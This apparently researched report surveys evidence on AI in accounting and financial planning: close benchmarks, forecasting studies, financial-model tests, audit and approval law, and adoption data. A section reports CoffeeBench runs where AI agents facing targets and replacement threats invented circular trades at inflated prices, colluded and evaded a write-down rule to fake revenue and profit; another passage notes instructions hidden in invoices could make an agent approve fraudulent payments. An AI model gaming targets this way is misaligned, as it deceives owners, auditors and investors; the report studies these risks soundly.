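- **Selection.** Benchek and colleagues kept the tasks that were hardest for AI. The task designers had originally tried to make the study's four tasks hard for AI too, but the simplified versions no longer were.

The very low Pass^8 scores have an additional cause, which is the demand for complete correctness. The table shows how often a model would fully complete a task with 14 criteria if it had the same chance of meeting each one, and if its mistakes were independent:

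| Chance of meeting each criterion | Fully correct on one attempt | Fully correct on all eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 23% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 49% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 87% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

A model that misunderstands a task will fail many criteria at once, so its mistakes aren't independent. Still, a model could meet each criterion 95% of the time and have a Pass^8 close to zero. The 12 accountants would probably have done badly on this measure too, but they were not asked to do each task eight times.

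The human score needs as much caution as the AI scores. Mercor's article calls the participants junior accountants, although five and a half years of experience is not especially junior. They didn't know the companies and had no colleagues to ask. The tasks also contained hidden requirements that built on each other, so overlooking a single number could lose them most of the points. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-career one 55%. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the results of the independent experts, who got nearly everything right on the harder versions. The experts may have been more experienced, taken more time or worked under better conditions.

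Twenty perfect attempts are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a model that fails one attempt in ten would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20, and these attempts covered only four different tasks. But models have been improving on those four tasks, so the tasks they fail today may not stay difficult for long. OpenAI's o3 exceeded the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%.

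### Can an accountant catch the mistakes?

Companies don't need an AI agent to be right eight times out of eight if someone can easily find and fix its mistakes. But many errors in closing the books are harder to notice than a payment posted to the wrong invoice.

In a public sample task from APEX-Accounting, for example, a law firm had paid $23,500 to outside attorneys for work on a client's case. An addendum allowed the firm to recover this cost, so it should have been recorded as an asset, but the books showed it as an expense. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of recoverable costs with the matching account in the general ledger. Both showed $0, so it reported that they agreed and the accounts needed no adjustment, without ever opening the addendum. A reviewer who looked only at the model's answer would have seen a reconciliation with no differences. To find the mistake,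 the reviewer would have had to go through the files again, which is most of the work the AI was meant to save.

The model failed this task mainly because it missed a document, which is the less common kind of failure. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the three best models and classed 53 of them as errors in reasoning. Typically, the model found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate numbers, but then used the wrong basis for the final entry or dropped a correct result. No failure came from misusing the software. Reasoning errors should be somewhat easier to review, because the correct number may be visible in the model's working.

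Running the same task several times would also help, because the reviewer could look where the answers disagree. Claude Fable 5's answers would often disagree, since it got fewer than one in ten of the tasks it could solve right every time. Matching answers can still be wrong, because different models sometimes make the same mistake. On one task about a new tenant, both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reported the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole company. A majority vote between AI agents, like the one in the supplier invoice example, would have accepted that answer.

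Extra attempts also cost money on long tasks. With a budget of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32 per attempt, about the same as 48 minutes of an accountant's time at US median pay. Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $5 and scored within four points of Claude Fable 5. A company that ran Claude Fable 5 three times on each task and then had an accountant review the results might save little or nothing compared with having the accountant do the task. With Muse Spark 1.1, or with simpler tasks like those in Mercor's study, the same procedure would be much cheaper than a person.

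Before selecting the final tasks, Benchek and colleagues removed 24 in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information, partly because those would have needed a person to reply. The final tasks therefore leave out asking for information, which accountants do constantly during a close. In one of the remaining tasks, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted donations. A careful accountant would probably have emailed the director to ask for the donor's letter. An AI agent could send the same email, but it would first have to recognize that the report wasn't enough.

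## Can AI do budgeting, forecasting and financial analysis?

AI can find figures, calculate where results missed the budget, and produce forecasts comparable to managers' own. It is less reliable at building financial models that other people can check and change. AI agents have mostly done badly in simulations where they manage a company's money over a long period. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI can get a company's managers to agree on a budget.

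Financial planning and analysis (FP&A) begins roughly when the month-end close ends. The team gathers the figures, explains why they differ from the plan, updates the forecast, models the options, and gets managers to agree on what to do next.

### What a variance explains

Suppose the chair maker also sells stools. It budgeted for 1,000 in March at $50 each, but sold 900 at $54:

| | Stools | Price | Revenue |
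| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | 1,000 | $50 | $50,000 |
| Actual | 900 | $54 | $48,600 |
| Variance | –100 | +$4 | –$1,400 |

Analysts split the $1,400 shortfall into volume and price effects. Selling 100 fewer stools at the budgeted $50 lost $5,000, and charging $4 more for the other 900 gained $3,600. The split depends partly on convention. Valuing the missing stools at $54 instead would give a volume loss of $5,400 and a price gain of $4,000.

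A spreadsheet can do this arithmetic, and a language model can turn it into a paragraph for the monthly report. But the arithmetic doesn't show why customers bought fewer stools. Perhaps the higher price put them off. If each stool costs $30 to make, the price rise was still a good decision, because profit went up from $20,000 to $21,600. Perhaps one retailer closed for repairs and will order its 100 stools in April. Or perhaps a competitor has permanently won that retailer's business. The variance is the same in all three cases, but the company should respond differently to each.

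AI can search the company's records for the reason. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that identifies which costs explain a quarter's variance from plan. It finds the departments with the largest gaps, the types of expense involved, and any notes about the causes. The example uses an invented company to illustrate the design and doesn't test it. Such a system also needs someone to have written down the cause. An AI agent could email the salesperson to ask, but a salesperson who neglected the retailer might blame the price instead.

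The consulting firm EY lists variance analysis among the routine manual tasks that AI can automate. That seems right for the calculation and the first draft of the commentary, but not for finding out what happened at the retailer.

### Gathering the figures

The best current evidence on how well AI gathers figures comes from investment analysis, not internal planning. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests AI agents on the research that financial analysts do with company filings. On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 69.47%, taking about three and a half minutes and costing $4.83 per test. Much cheaper models came close, including Inkling 2 Small, which scored 67.54% at 18 cents per test. GPT-6.2 Astra cost more than Claude Fable 5.2, at $7.98 per test, but scored 60.75%.

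Even the best model therefore gets about three in ten of these tasks wrong, and a company's internal data are often harder to use than its public filings. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2025), 61% of financial planning and analysis staff said unreliable data held back their use of technology, and 60% said the same of inaccessible data. Almost all (96%) used spreadsheets, and AI failed most of the spreadsheet workflows in *FINCH*, some of which involve budgeting.

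### Are AI forecasts better than managers' forecasts?

Machine learning was already competing with corporate forecasters a decade ago. *Revenue Forecasting for Enterprise Products* (2017) compared machine-learning forecasts with those of finance experts at Microsoft, for divisions that together brought in more than half of the company's revenue. For total revenue one quarter ahead, machine learning was more accurate three quarters in a row. In the first quarter, its error was 53% smaller than the experts'. The experts were hard to beat, since their errors were below 5%. But Microsoft was testing its own system, and if the two methods were equally good, machine learning would still win all three quarters one time in eight.

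Human forecasters also have predictable biases that software can correct. *Expectations Matter* found that machine-learning forecasts of company earnings beat stock analysts' forecasts by correcting such biases. Managers may be more biased than outside analysts because some earn a bonus for beating the budget.

Daimler Mobility, the carmaker's financing business, used machine learning to produce an 18-month forecast and update it every month. According to *Machine Learning for Financial Forecasting, Planning and Analysis* (2021), a key advantage was that managers could see problems and react sooner.

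People often adjust the software's forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts of demand for individual products. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially if the change was large. This would be expected if the people adjusting forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

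A field experiment gives a more favorable picture of human judgment. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, studied a chain of spare parts stores with 24 merchants and 17,476 products. An algorithm used forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. Letting the merchants override those forecasts raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. Both findings can be true because accuracy and profit are different goals. A store that runs out of a profitable part loses the sale, whereas an extra part can sit on the shelf until somebody buys it, so a merchant who deliberately guesses high may increase profit even if the forecast becomes less accurate.

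People also treat AI forecasts differently from older statistical ones. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (2026), McKinley, Brau and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments and examined about 575,000 observations from a retailer that switched to an AI system. Planners reacted more strongly to errors made by AI, but they adjusted its forecasts less as the system improved. John Aloysius, one of the researchers, recommends that people step in only when they know about an event that the system doesn't, such as a strike at a supplier. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents make these adjustments too. The agents would need evidence of the strike, which may not be written down if a buyer heard about it by phone.

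One experiment gives an idea of how much finance chiefs' expectations depend on more than public information. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chiefs of real public companies and compared its answers with the chiefs' own survey answers from 2002 to 2025. The model could search the web and, where available, see a chief's earlier answers. Its answers accounted for 27% of the variation in the chiefs' optimism about the US economy, but only 7% of the variation in the revenue growth they expected at their own companies. The gap could partly reflect inside knowledge and partly noise in the chiefs' guesses. The experiment didn't test whose forecasts were more accurate.

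### From a forecast to a decision

A model can forecast sales accurately and still mislead managers about what to do. Suppose the chair maker raises its stool prices every September, when students furnish their rooms and sales peak. A machine-learning model learns that high prices go with high sales, and it forecasts September well. If a manager then uses it to estimate the effect of raising prices in February, the model may predict that sales would go up.

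*Machine Learning for Financial Forecasting, Planning and Analysis* warns against using forecasting models directly to answer questions such as how a price change would affect sales, and recommends a method called double machine learning. One model predicts sales from everything except the price, such as the season, and another predicts the price from the same information. The analyst then checks whether sales were lower than predicted when the price was higher than predicted. This works only if the data include the other things that affected both. If the company raised prices whenever a salesperson heard that a competitor was short of stock, and nobody recorded those shortages, the answer will be wrong.

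Companies usually compare their options in a financial model, a spreadsheet that calculates profit and cash from a set of assumptions. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents build such spreadsheets from scratch, using tasks from modeling competitions and a training course. An AI grader scored the spreadsheets on accuracy, formulas and layout. The top score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks but 72.6 on medium-hard tasks, which recent graduates can't do without help from an experienced modeler.

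Several agents typed in correct results where there should have been formulas. This matters because, as Yen and colleagues point out, senior managers routinely challenge an analyst's assumptions and try out their own. If a manager changes the growth rate from 5% to 2% in a spreadsheet without formulas, the profit figure won't change. The sample task supplies assumptions such as the interest rate, so it doesn't test whether an agent would choose sensible ones.

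Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, did require agents to find the data and form assumptions. Experts graded ten financial models from each of three sources:

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 58 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

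The agents were good at extracting information from documents but poor at turning it into a precise, auditable model. GPT-5.4 still beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks. Most of the tasks concerned takeovers, valuations and loans. The two closest to corporate planning were projections of a company's profit, balance sheet and cash flow. GPT-5.4 scored 6 points higher than the expert on one of these and 28 points lower on the other.

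The last row of the table matters more than the average scores. If an analyst needs five hours to correct a usable draft and the full 18.3 hours to replace a bad one, the average time per task would fall to 7.7 hours with GPT-5.4's drafts, but only to 13 hours with Claude Opus 4.6's. OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since, so the savings today are probably larger.

### Can AI manage a company's money for eleven years?

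*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests longer-term decisions in EnterpriseArena, a simulation from March 2026. AI agents manage the finances of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash. A run lasts 132 months but ends early, with a score of zero, if cash falls below zero.

Each month the agent can check the cash balance, read past records, study the market or ask for a cash forecast. It then either closes the books, tries to raise money or does nothing. Closing the books is the only way to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, but it means the agent can't try to raise money that month. An attempt to raise money may fail, and if it succeeds, the company gets 70% to 100% of what it asked for, one to six months later. Loans are easier to get than new investment, but the company has to pay interest. The final score is the remaining cash plus five times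 the last year's revenue, minus $5,000 for each check or report the agent requested.

| Who ran the company | Runs survived | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two finance professionals | 100% | $152.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $20.0 million |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | $16.1 million |
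| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $16.0 million |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | $0 |

Han and colleagues report that 16% of the AI runs survived, although the rates in the table average 19%. Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when the simulated economy worsened. The professionals built a large cash reserve in the first 20 months and closed the books in 94% of months. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99% of months. Qwen3.5-397B requested many forecasts but never closed the books, and it waited to raise money until its cash had nearly run out.

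These look more like failures of sustained attention than of financial judgment. Qwen3.5-9B also beat a Qwen3.5 model about 44 times larger, so the test probably doesn't measure general ability. The choice between closing the books and raising money is artificial, because a real finance department does both. The two experts who checked the simulator's realism may also have been the two professionals who played, since their years of experience match. If so, they were more familiar with the simulator than the AI agents were.

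Newer models have done somewhat better in a similar test. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a software startup for 500 simulated days, managing its prices, advertising and budget. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished their best runs with more than the $1 million they started with, but most other models struggled to avoid bankruptcy. A simple program with fixed rules beat all of them. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran competing coffee businesses for 90 simulated days, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned slightly more than GPT-6 Astra. Since the agents traded only with each other, the result doesn't show how either model would do against a person.

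### Getting managers to agree

A budget also commits managers to targets. Suppose the chair maker's sales manager expects to sell 1,100 stools but proposes a target of 950, which would be easier to beat. The factory manager wants to plan for 1,200, which would justify a new machine. AI might forecast 1,080 and show that the sales manager has guessed low four years in a row, but somebody with authority over both managers still has to set the target and hold them to it.

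Surveys suggest that budgeting is slow. AFP (2026) surveyed 332 finance practitioners and found that a budget takes 8.7 weeks on average, the same as three years earlier, despite widespread use of planning software. Only 46% said their company's operations were effectively aligned. In FP&Trends' *From Ambition to Execution* (2025), 42% of respondents said the main barrier to integrated plans was a lack of shared processes or support across departments, twice as many as blamed the lack of a common planning system.

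If calculation were the main cause of delay, better software should have shortened the process. But only 18% of teams in the FP&A Trends survey used generative AI in 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what current AI could do. An agent that collects every department's figures and flags contradictions on the first day might save weeks, even if people do all the bargaining.

### How do analysts spend their time?

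Some people argue that planning jobs are safe because planning is strategic. Others reply that analysts spend much of the week collecting data and writing slides, which AI can already do. The available time-use figures mostly support the second view:

| Share of FP&A teams' time | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting and validating data | 46% | 47% |
| Insight, and supporting decisions or action | 31% | 32% |
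| Everything else | 23% | 21% |

The 2026 figures come from *The Readiness Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) and the 2025 figures from FP&A Trends, which ran both surveys. OneStream sponsored both. It employs Chatterjee and sells planning software, so it benefits if finance chiefs believe their staff are wasting time. Respondents estimated their team's time rather than recording it. Only 5% of the 2025 respondents were analysts or accountants, while 67% were directors or more senior. Junior analysts may well spend more than half of their time on data.

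The categories mix work that AI could do with work that needs people. Validating data can mean discovering that two regions count returns differently and persuading one of them to change, and "insight" can include commentary that a language model drafts in seconds. Still, if AI only halved the time spent on data, a team of ten would save the equivalent of 2.35 people's work. That is a large saving for a supposedly safe occupation, and it fits with the exposure scores that are at least as high for analysts as for clerks.

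Companies could use the time AI saves for more analysis instead of cutting staff, since only 19% of teams can work through a what-if scenario within a day, according to Chatterjee. Teams that use AI report spending more of their time on insight, but the survey can't show that AI was the cause, because well-run teams with good data may adopt AI sooner.

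## Which finance decisions must a person still approve?

US law requires people to sign a listed company's accounts, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each invoice, payment or journal entry behind them. Companies set most of those approval requirements themselves and can change them.

Legal limits on what AI may do remain even if the models improve. In tests, the best models still make mistakes on most of the hard month-end tasks, though the next models may not. But even a perfect model couldn't certify the accounts, because the law requires the company's officers to do it. A company may, however, let a mediocre model post entries unsupervised, as long as its other controls reliably catch the errors.

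| Decision | Who approves it | What requires this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certifying the quarterly and annual accounts | Chief executive and finance chief | Federal law |
| Assessing the company's controls each year | Management | Federal law |
| Checking that assessment | Outside auditor | Federal law, for some companies |
| Paying a large invoice | Usually a manager | Company policy |
| Accepting the retailer's $600 deduction | Whoever the company chooses | Company policy |
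| Posting a payment that matches an invoice | Often nobody | Company policy |

The first three rows apply to companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly listed companies. If the chair maker is privately owned, its owners and its bank decide how much checking they want. Debt-collection law restricts what AI callers may do, but it doesn't require a person to approve each call.

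### What executives have to sign

The main rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify each quarterly and annual report (U.S. Code, 2010). They must confirm that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no false or misleading statement about anything important. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts.

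Under Section 906, both officers must also state in writing that the report fully complies with the reporting rules, according to the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't comply can get up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offense is willful, a threat that would not deter an AI agent.

The words "as far as they know" protect a finance chief who signs in good faith after an AI agent has misread a lease. They give less protection to a finance chief who never asked how the agent works. If nobody at the company can explain how the agent produces its entries, the finance chief has little basis for certifying the controls.

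Section 404 requires management to assess those controls every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine them and report on whether they work, which is called attestation. The SEC (2020) exempted some low-revenue companies from attestation but not from management's own assessment.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much bigger exemption. Only companies that have reported for at least 60 months and have a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $2 billion would still need attestation (Venable, *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform*, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, writes that about 81% of the US companies in the SEC's analysis would not need attestation, though some are already exempt. The law could therefore require less human checking even if AI didn't improve. Executives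 at the newly exempt companies would still sign, but no outside auditor would have to give an opinion on their controls, including those over AI.

### What if one AI agent enters and approves a payment?

Segregation of duties means whoever enters a payment may not approve it. If one clerk at the chair maker could add a supplier, enter its invoice and release the money, they could invent a supplier and collect the payments. When the work is divided, this fraud takes two dishonest people. The second person may also notice honest mistakes.

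SEC rules require management to judge a listed company's controls against a recognized framework, and most US companies use one from COSO, a body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't mention segregation of duties, but it is a standard control in the COSO framework, so a listed company that gives it up needs a convincing substitute.

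People could use an AI agent to steal, although the agent itself has no bank account and so is unlikely to invent a supplier to pay itself. An employee who can edit its instructions could tell it to approve everything from one supplier, and an outsider could hide an instruction in the text of an invoice. If the same agent enters and approves payments, a single instruction could get a fraudulent payment both entered and approved. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that people who can change an AI system's settings not approve or review its output.

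In one of COSO's examples, more than one party must approve a change to the confidence threshold for automatic posting, and staff then check a sample of the new postings. This seems sensible, because anyone who lowers the threshold from 95% to 85% is in effect approving many future payments without seeing them.

A company could also have one agent enter payments and a second approve them. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the first agent gets 360 of 18,000 invoices a month wrong, or 2%. An approver that catches 90% of those errors leaves 36. A copy of the same model may misread the same documents in the same way, and if it catches only 30%, 252 errors remain. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, or checking them against a program with fixed rules. Models from different companies are safer than two copies of one model, but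 they can still make the same mistake, as two did about a tenant's floor area.

### Which rules about AI are binding?

Most of the binding rules predate AI. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards that auditors of listed companies must follow. These standards affect what evidence auditors ask companies for, though the PCAOB doesn't regulate the companies' own bookkeeping. *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit*, from California's association of accountants (CalCPA), describes AI audit tools as still largely governed by existing standards.

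In November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed five current standard-setting projects. None is specifically about AI, though the one on fraud may deal with technology. PCAOB staff are also preparing guidance on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The guidance will cover auditors' use of AI and how a company's use of AI in financial reporting affects its audit. Staff guidance isn't binding, and an earlier example, the PCAOB's *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information*, carries a notice that it is not a rule and that the board hasn't approved it.

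Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on AI and that audit firms needed clear guidance on testing and documenting AI models (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The government installed new leadership in early 2026. Commenters then sent dozens of letters urging the board to put AI near the top of its agenda (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026). The new chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job but will make accounting stronger (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

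Auditors of private companies generally follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs. Its standards board is still considering whether to issue guidance on generative AI and agents, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

COSO's AI guidance is voluntary too, but it may still matter because auditors who already use COSO's framework have an obvious reason to consult it. COSO's sponsors represent people who design and check controls for a living, so they have some interest in recommending more of them. Even so, the guidance recommends human review in proportion to the risk rather than at every step, and it allows automated checks of changes to AI systems.

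### What AI agents did to meet a target

Managers sometimes inflate revenue because their jobs depend on it. Sugiura and colleagues, from Sakana AI and KPMG's audit firm in Japan, tested whether AI agents would do the same in CoffeeBench, their simulated coffee market. In the ordinary 90-day runs, no model they evaluated traded with its rival coffee roaster or messaged it.

In the 30-day simulations that followed, both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue, more than any model had managed without a target. Each agent was told that it would be replaced if it failed, that profit was irrelevant, and that it could decide for itself how to meet the target. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and four models took turns running the other.

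On the first day of one run, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, when consumers would pay at most about $30. Each roaster would record $30,000 in revenue and end up with as much coffee as before, and payment would be due in 90 days, after the simulation ended. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same target, refused because the revenue would have no economic substance. Other models often agreed to such circular trades.

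In another version, the target was $8,000 in profit. Two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other 1 kg of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7, so each roaster recorded a profit of about $11,993. The purchases did not reduce this profit, because a company records goods as an asset until it sells or uses them. One roaster then turned down real orders from shops, because filling them would have meant roasting the coffee it had bought and recording the $12,000 as an expense.

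The table shows how many runs out of three included a circular trade at an inflated price:

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with stock written down to market prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that wrote down overpriced stock at the end of the run made the trades mostly pointless. But the two GPT-6 Astra agents got around it. They stopped selling specialty coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed.

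This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would falsify a real company's accounts. The simulation counted every delivered sale as revenue, but US accounting rules require a contract to have commercial substance, so an accountant should refuse to record the coffee swap as revenue. The agents faced no auditor or prosecutor, and their instructions practically encouraged cheating. Adding one sentence that either banned fraud or warned of an audit eliminated the trades at inflated prices. Each pairing was also run only three times, and a model that accepted a third of such offers would still have about a 30% chance of refusing three in a row. KPMG sells audits, so it benefits if companies worry about AI fraud.

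The experiment shows that a capable model can invent an accounting scheme that nobody suggested to it. It is also a reason not to let an agent with a sales target decide when revenue counts as earned, just as a company wouldn't leave that decision to its sales manager. The results for two copies of GPT-6 Astra are evidence against using one copy to approve another's work, but both copies had a target to meet, and an approver without one might have refused.

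### Does a required signature protect jobs?

A required signature protects the job of the person who signs. The chief executive and the finance chief certify the accounts whether the company has 20 finance staff or 2,000. Segregation of duties requires a few more people, such as one who can change an AI agent's settings and another who reviews its work. They could make up most of a small company's finance department, but only a small part of the team of 20 clerks in the earlier example.

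The number of people a company needs for approvals depends much more on how thoroughly they review the work. Suppose AI prepares all 18,000 of that team's monthly invoices, including the difficult ones. A clerk works 150 hours a month and would take 10 minutes to do each invoice by hand.

| What the reviewer does | Hours a month | Clerks needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redoes every invoice | 3,000 | 20 |
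| Compares each one with the order and delivery record (3 minutes) | 900 | 6 |
| Reads each one (1 minute) | 300 | 2 |
| Redoes a random 5% | 150 | 1 |
| Clicks "approve" on each one (10 seconds) | 50 | 0.3 |

A company could therefore require a person to approve every invoice and still lose almost the whole team. In the last row, the reviewer approves 360 invoices an hour and probably catches very few errors. The company would learn more by redoing a random 5% of the invoices. If 2% of all the invoices are wrong, the sample would contain about 18 of the 360 errors, which is enough to show that the AI needs fixing but leaves the other 342 uncorrected.

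COSO accepts anything from redoing all of the AI's work to checking a sample chosen by risk. If a manager approves entries using only the AI's output, COSO treats the company as relying on the AI and expects it to keep more evidence, including the instructions, the settings and the model version. How much work this takes depends mainly on how many AI systems the company uses, not on how many invoices they process.

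The same is true of some checks that companies add after a mistake. COSO describes an AI process that recorded expected costs based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. Staff noticed during the month-end review, but the close took longer and the accounts needed an adjustment the following month. The company added alerts for changed billing patterns and had the controller, who runs the accounting department, review the system's logic at every close. This review adds work for one person, regardless of how many suppliers the company has.

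Review protects more jobs when checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it, as it would have with the law firm's $23,500 mistake. If an accountant needs four hours for a reconciliation and two and a half to review one properly, AI saves 38% of the time, compared with 90% for an invoice that someone reads for a minute. So approval rules probably protect accountants better than billing clerks, provided the company insists on a proper review.

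Finance chiefs may insist on more review than the law requires, because they are personally liable for what they sign. But they sign for the accounts as a whole, and a few wrong invoices rarely make a material difference to those. They have much more reason to pay for a careful review of a large revenue contract than for a second look at the retailer's $12,000 bill.

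## What have companies that adopted AI done with their finance staff?

Companies that use AI in their finance departments mostly report faster work rather than smaller teams. Finance chiefs expect cuts, especially among clerks, but they predicted much larger cuts for 2026 than they had seen in 2025. The evidence is limited because companies rarely publish how many people work in finance, and some have reasons to exaggerate what AI has done.

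### Accountants who use AI

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) is one of the few detailed studies of accountants who work with AI. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford (not the Choi who studied debt collectors) and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025 and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized companies. They got the data by working with a seller of AI accounting software, and nearly everyone surveyed used its product, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the study at length.

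| Measure | AI users compared with non-users |
| --- | --- |
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Billable hours | 21% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less |
| Time to finish the month-end close | 7.5 days less |
| Number of different accounts used in the ledger | 12% more |

The first three rows come from the survey, in which accountants described three consecutive workweeks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. The last two rows describe the companies' books.

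CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes that AI users didn't have significantly more clients overall, so the first figure doesn't necessarily mean that a firm could serve the same clients with 35% fewer accountants. An accountant might still have 20 clients but deal with 14 of them in a typical week instead of 9, which may make the clients happier. AI users also billed more hours, so they weren't simply doing the same work in less time.

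The accountants spent about 3.4 fewer hours on data entry in a 40-hour week, which would save a team of 20 the work of 1.7 people. They seem to have used that time to talk to clients and check their work.

Closing the books 7.5 days sooner means finishing about two weeks after the end of the month instead of about three. This doesn't show that accountants worked less, because they could close a week earlier with the same hours of work by classifying transactions throughout the month instead of leaving them to the end.

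The more detailed ledgers are the hardest result to interpret, because a company can use more accounts either by breaking costs down usefully or by classifying them inconsistently. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals, which makes costs easier to analyze. But software that put the electricity bill under "utilities" in March and "office costs" in April would also use more accounts.

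### Did the software cause these differences?

The survey results are correlations. Accountants who adopt new software early may have been faster to begin with, or they may have adopted it because they were so busy. Only about 10% of the accountants used AI in their daily routines, and another 10% had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Each group had roughly 28 people.

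The companies' books allow a better comparison, because different firms got the software at different times. Choi and Xie use this staggered timing, as they explain in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, a short summary of the project. Suppose one company takes 21 days to close its books before it gets the software and 15 days after, while a company still waiting for the software goes from 21 days to 20 over the same months. The comparison would then attribute five days of the reduction to the software instead of six.

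This method controls for lasting differences between companies, but not for other changes that happen around the time a company adopts the software. A company that starts using the software in June may have hired a more demanding controller in May. Choi and Xie describe both bookkeeping results cautiously, writing that AI adoption is "linked to" more detailed ledgers and that AI use "correlates with" faster closes.

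A randomized experiment would be more convincing, and Choi and Xie registered one in October 2024. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants. A coin flip would decide which of 100 accountants got AI, and the other 200 would only answer surveys. The registry entry lists no results, but it dates from April 2025, two months before the experiment was due to end. The paper reports a small pilot in which accountants randomly assigned to use AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately. Even the full experiment would not show how many accountants a firm employs a year or two later.

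### Who corrects the software?

The software gives a confidence score with each suggestion. Senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway, according to Murray. Some junior accountants made the opposite mistake and ignored suggestions they should have used, CFO Dive reports.

Experienced accountants were also more selective about which tasks they gave to AI. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorizing transactions and 3% less for accruals. That seems wise, since the best model in Benchek and colleagues' test did worst on schedules and accruals.

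Accountants in general, not only inexperienced ones, tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions, even when it suggested conflicting categories, according to MIT Sloan. Yet in the survey, 62% worried about AI errors, compared with 37% who worried about job stability.

These results favor keeping experienced accountants. Two juniors who approve whatever the software proposes may cost less than one senior, but they add little to the software's work. The results date from early 2025 or before, and better software should flag fewer transactions as uncertain. That would reduce the need for seniors' corrections but could make the remaining mistakes easier to miss.

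### How far has AI spread in finance departments?

Most finance departments have tried AI, but only a minority depend on it. Bain's *CFOs funded AI revolution, now they are joining it* reports that about 60% of finance organizations still had AI projects in pilots or limited production, and only 15% to 25% had machine learning or generative AI in full production across finance.

Using AI at full scale doesn't always save work. About 12% used machine learning at full scale for forecasting, but Bain found that many of them ran the AI forecasts alongside their old planning process and didn't fully trust either. Running both means staff still spend the hours that the old forecasts took.

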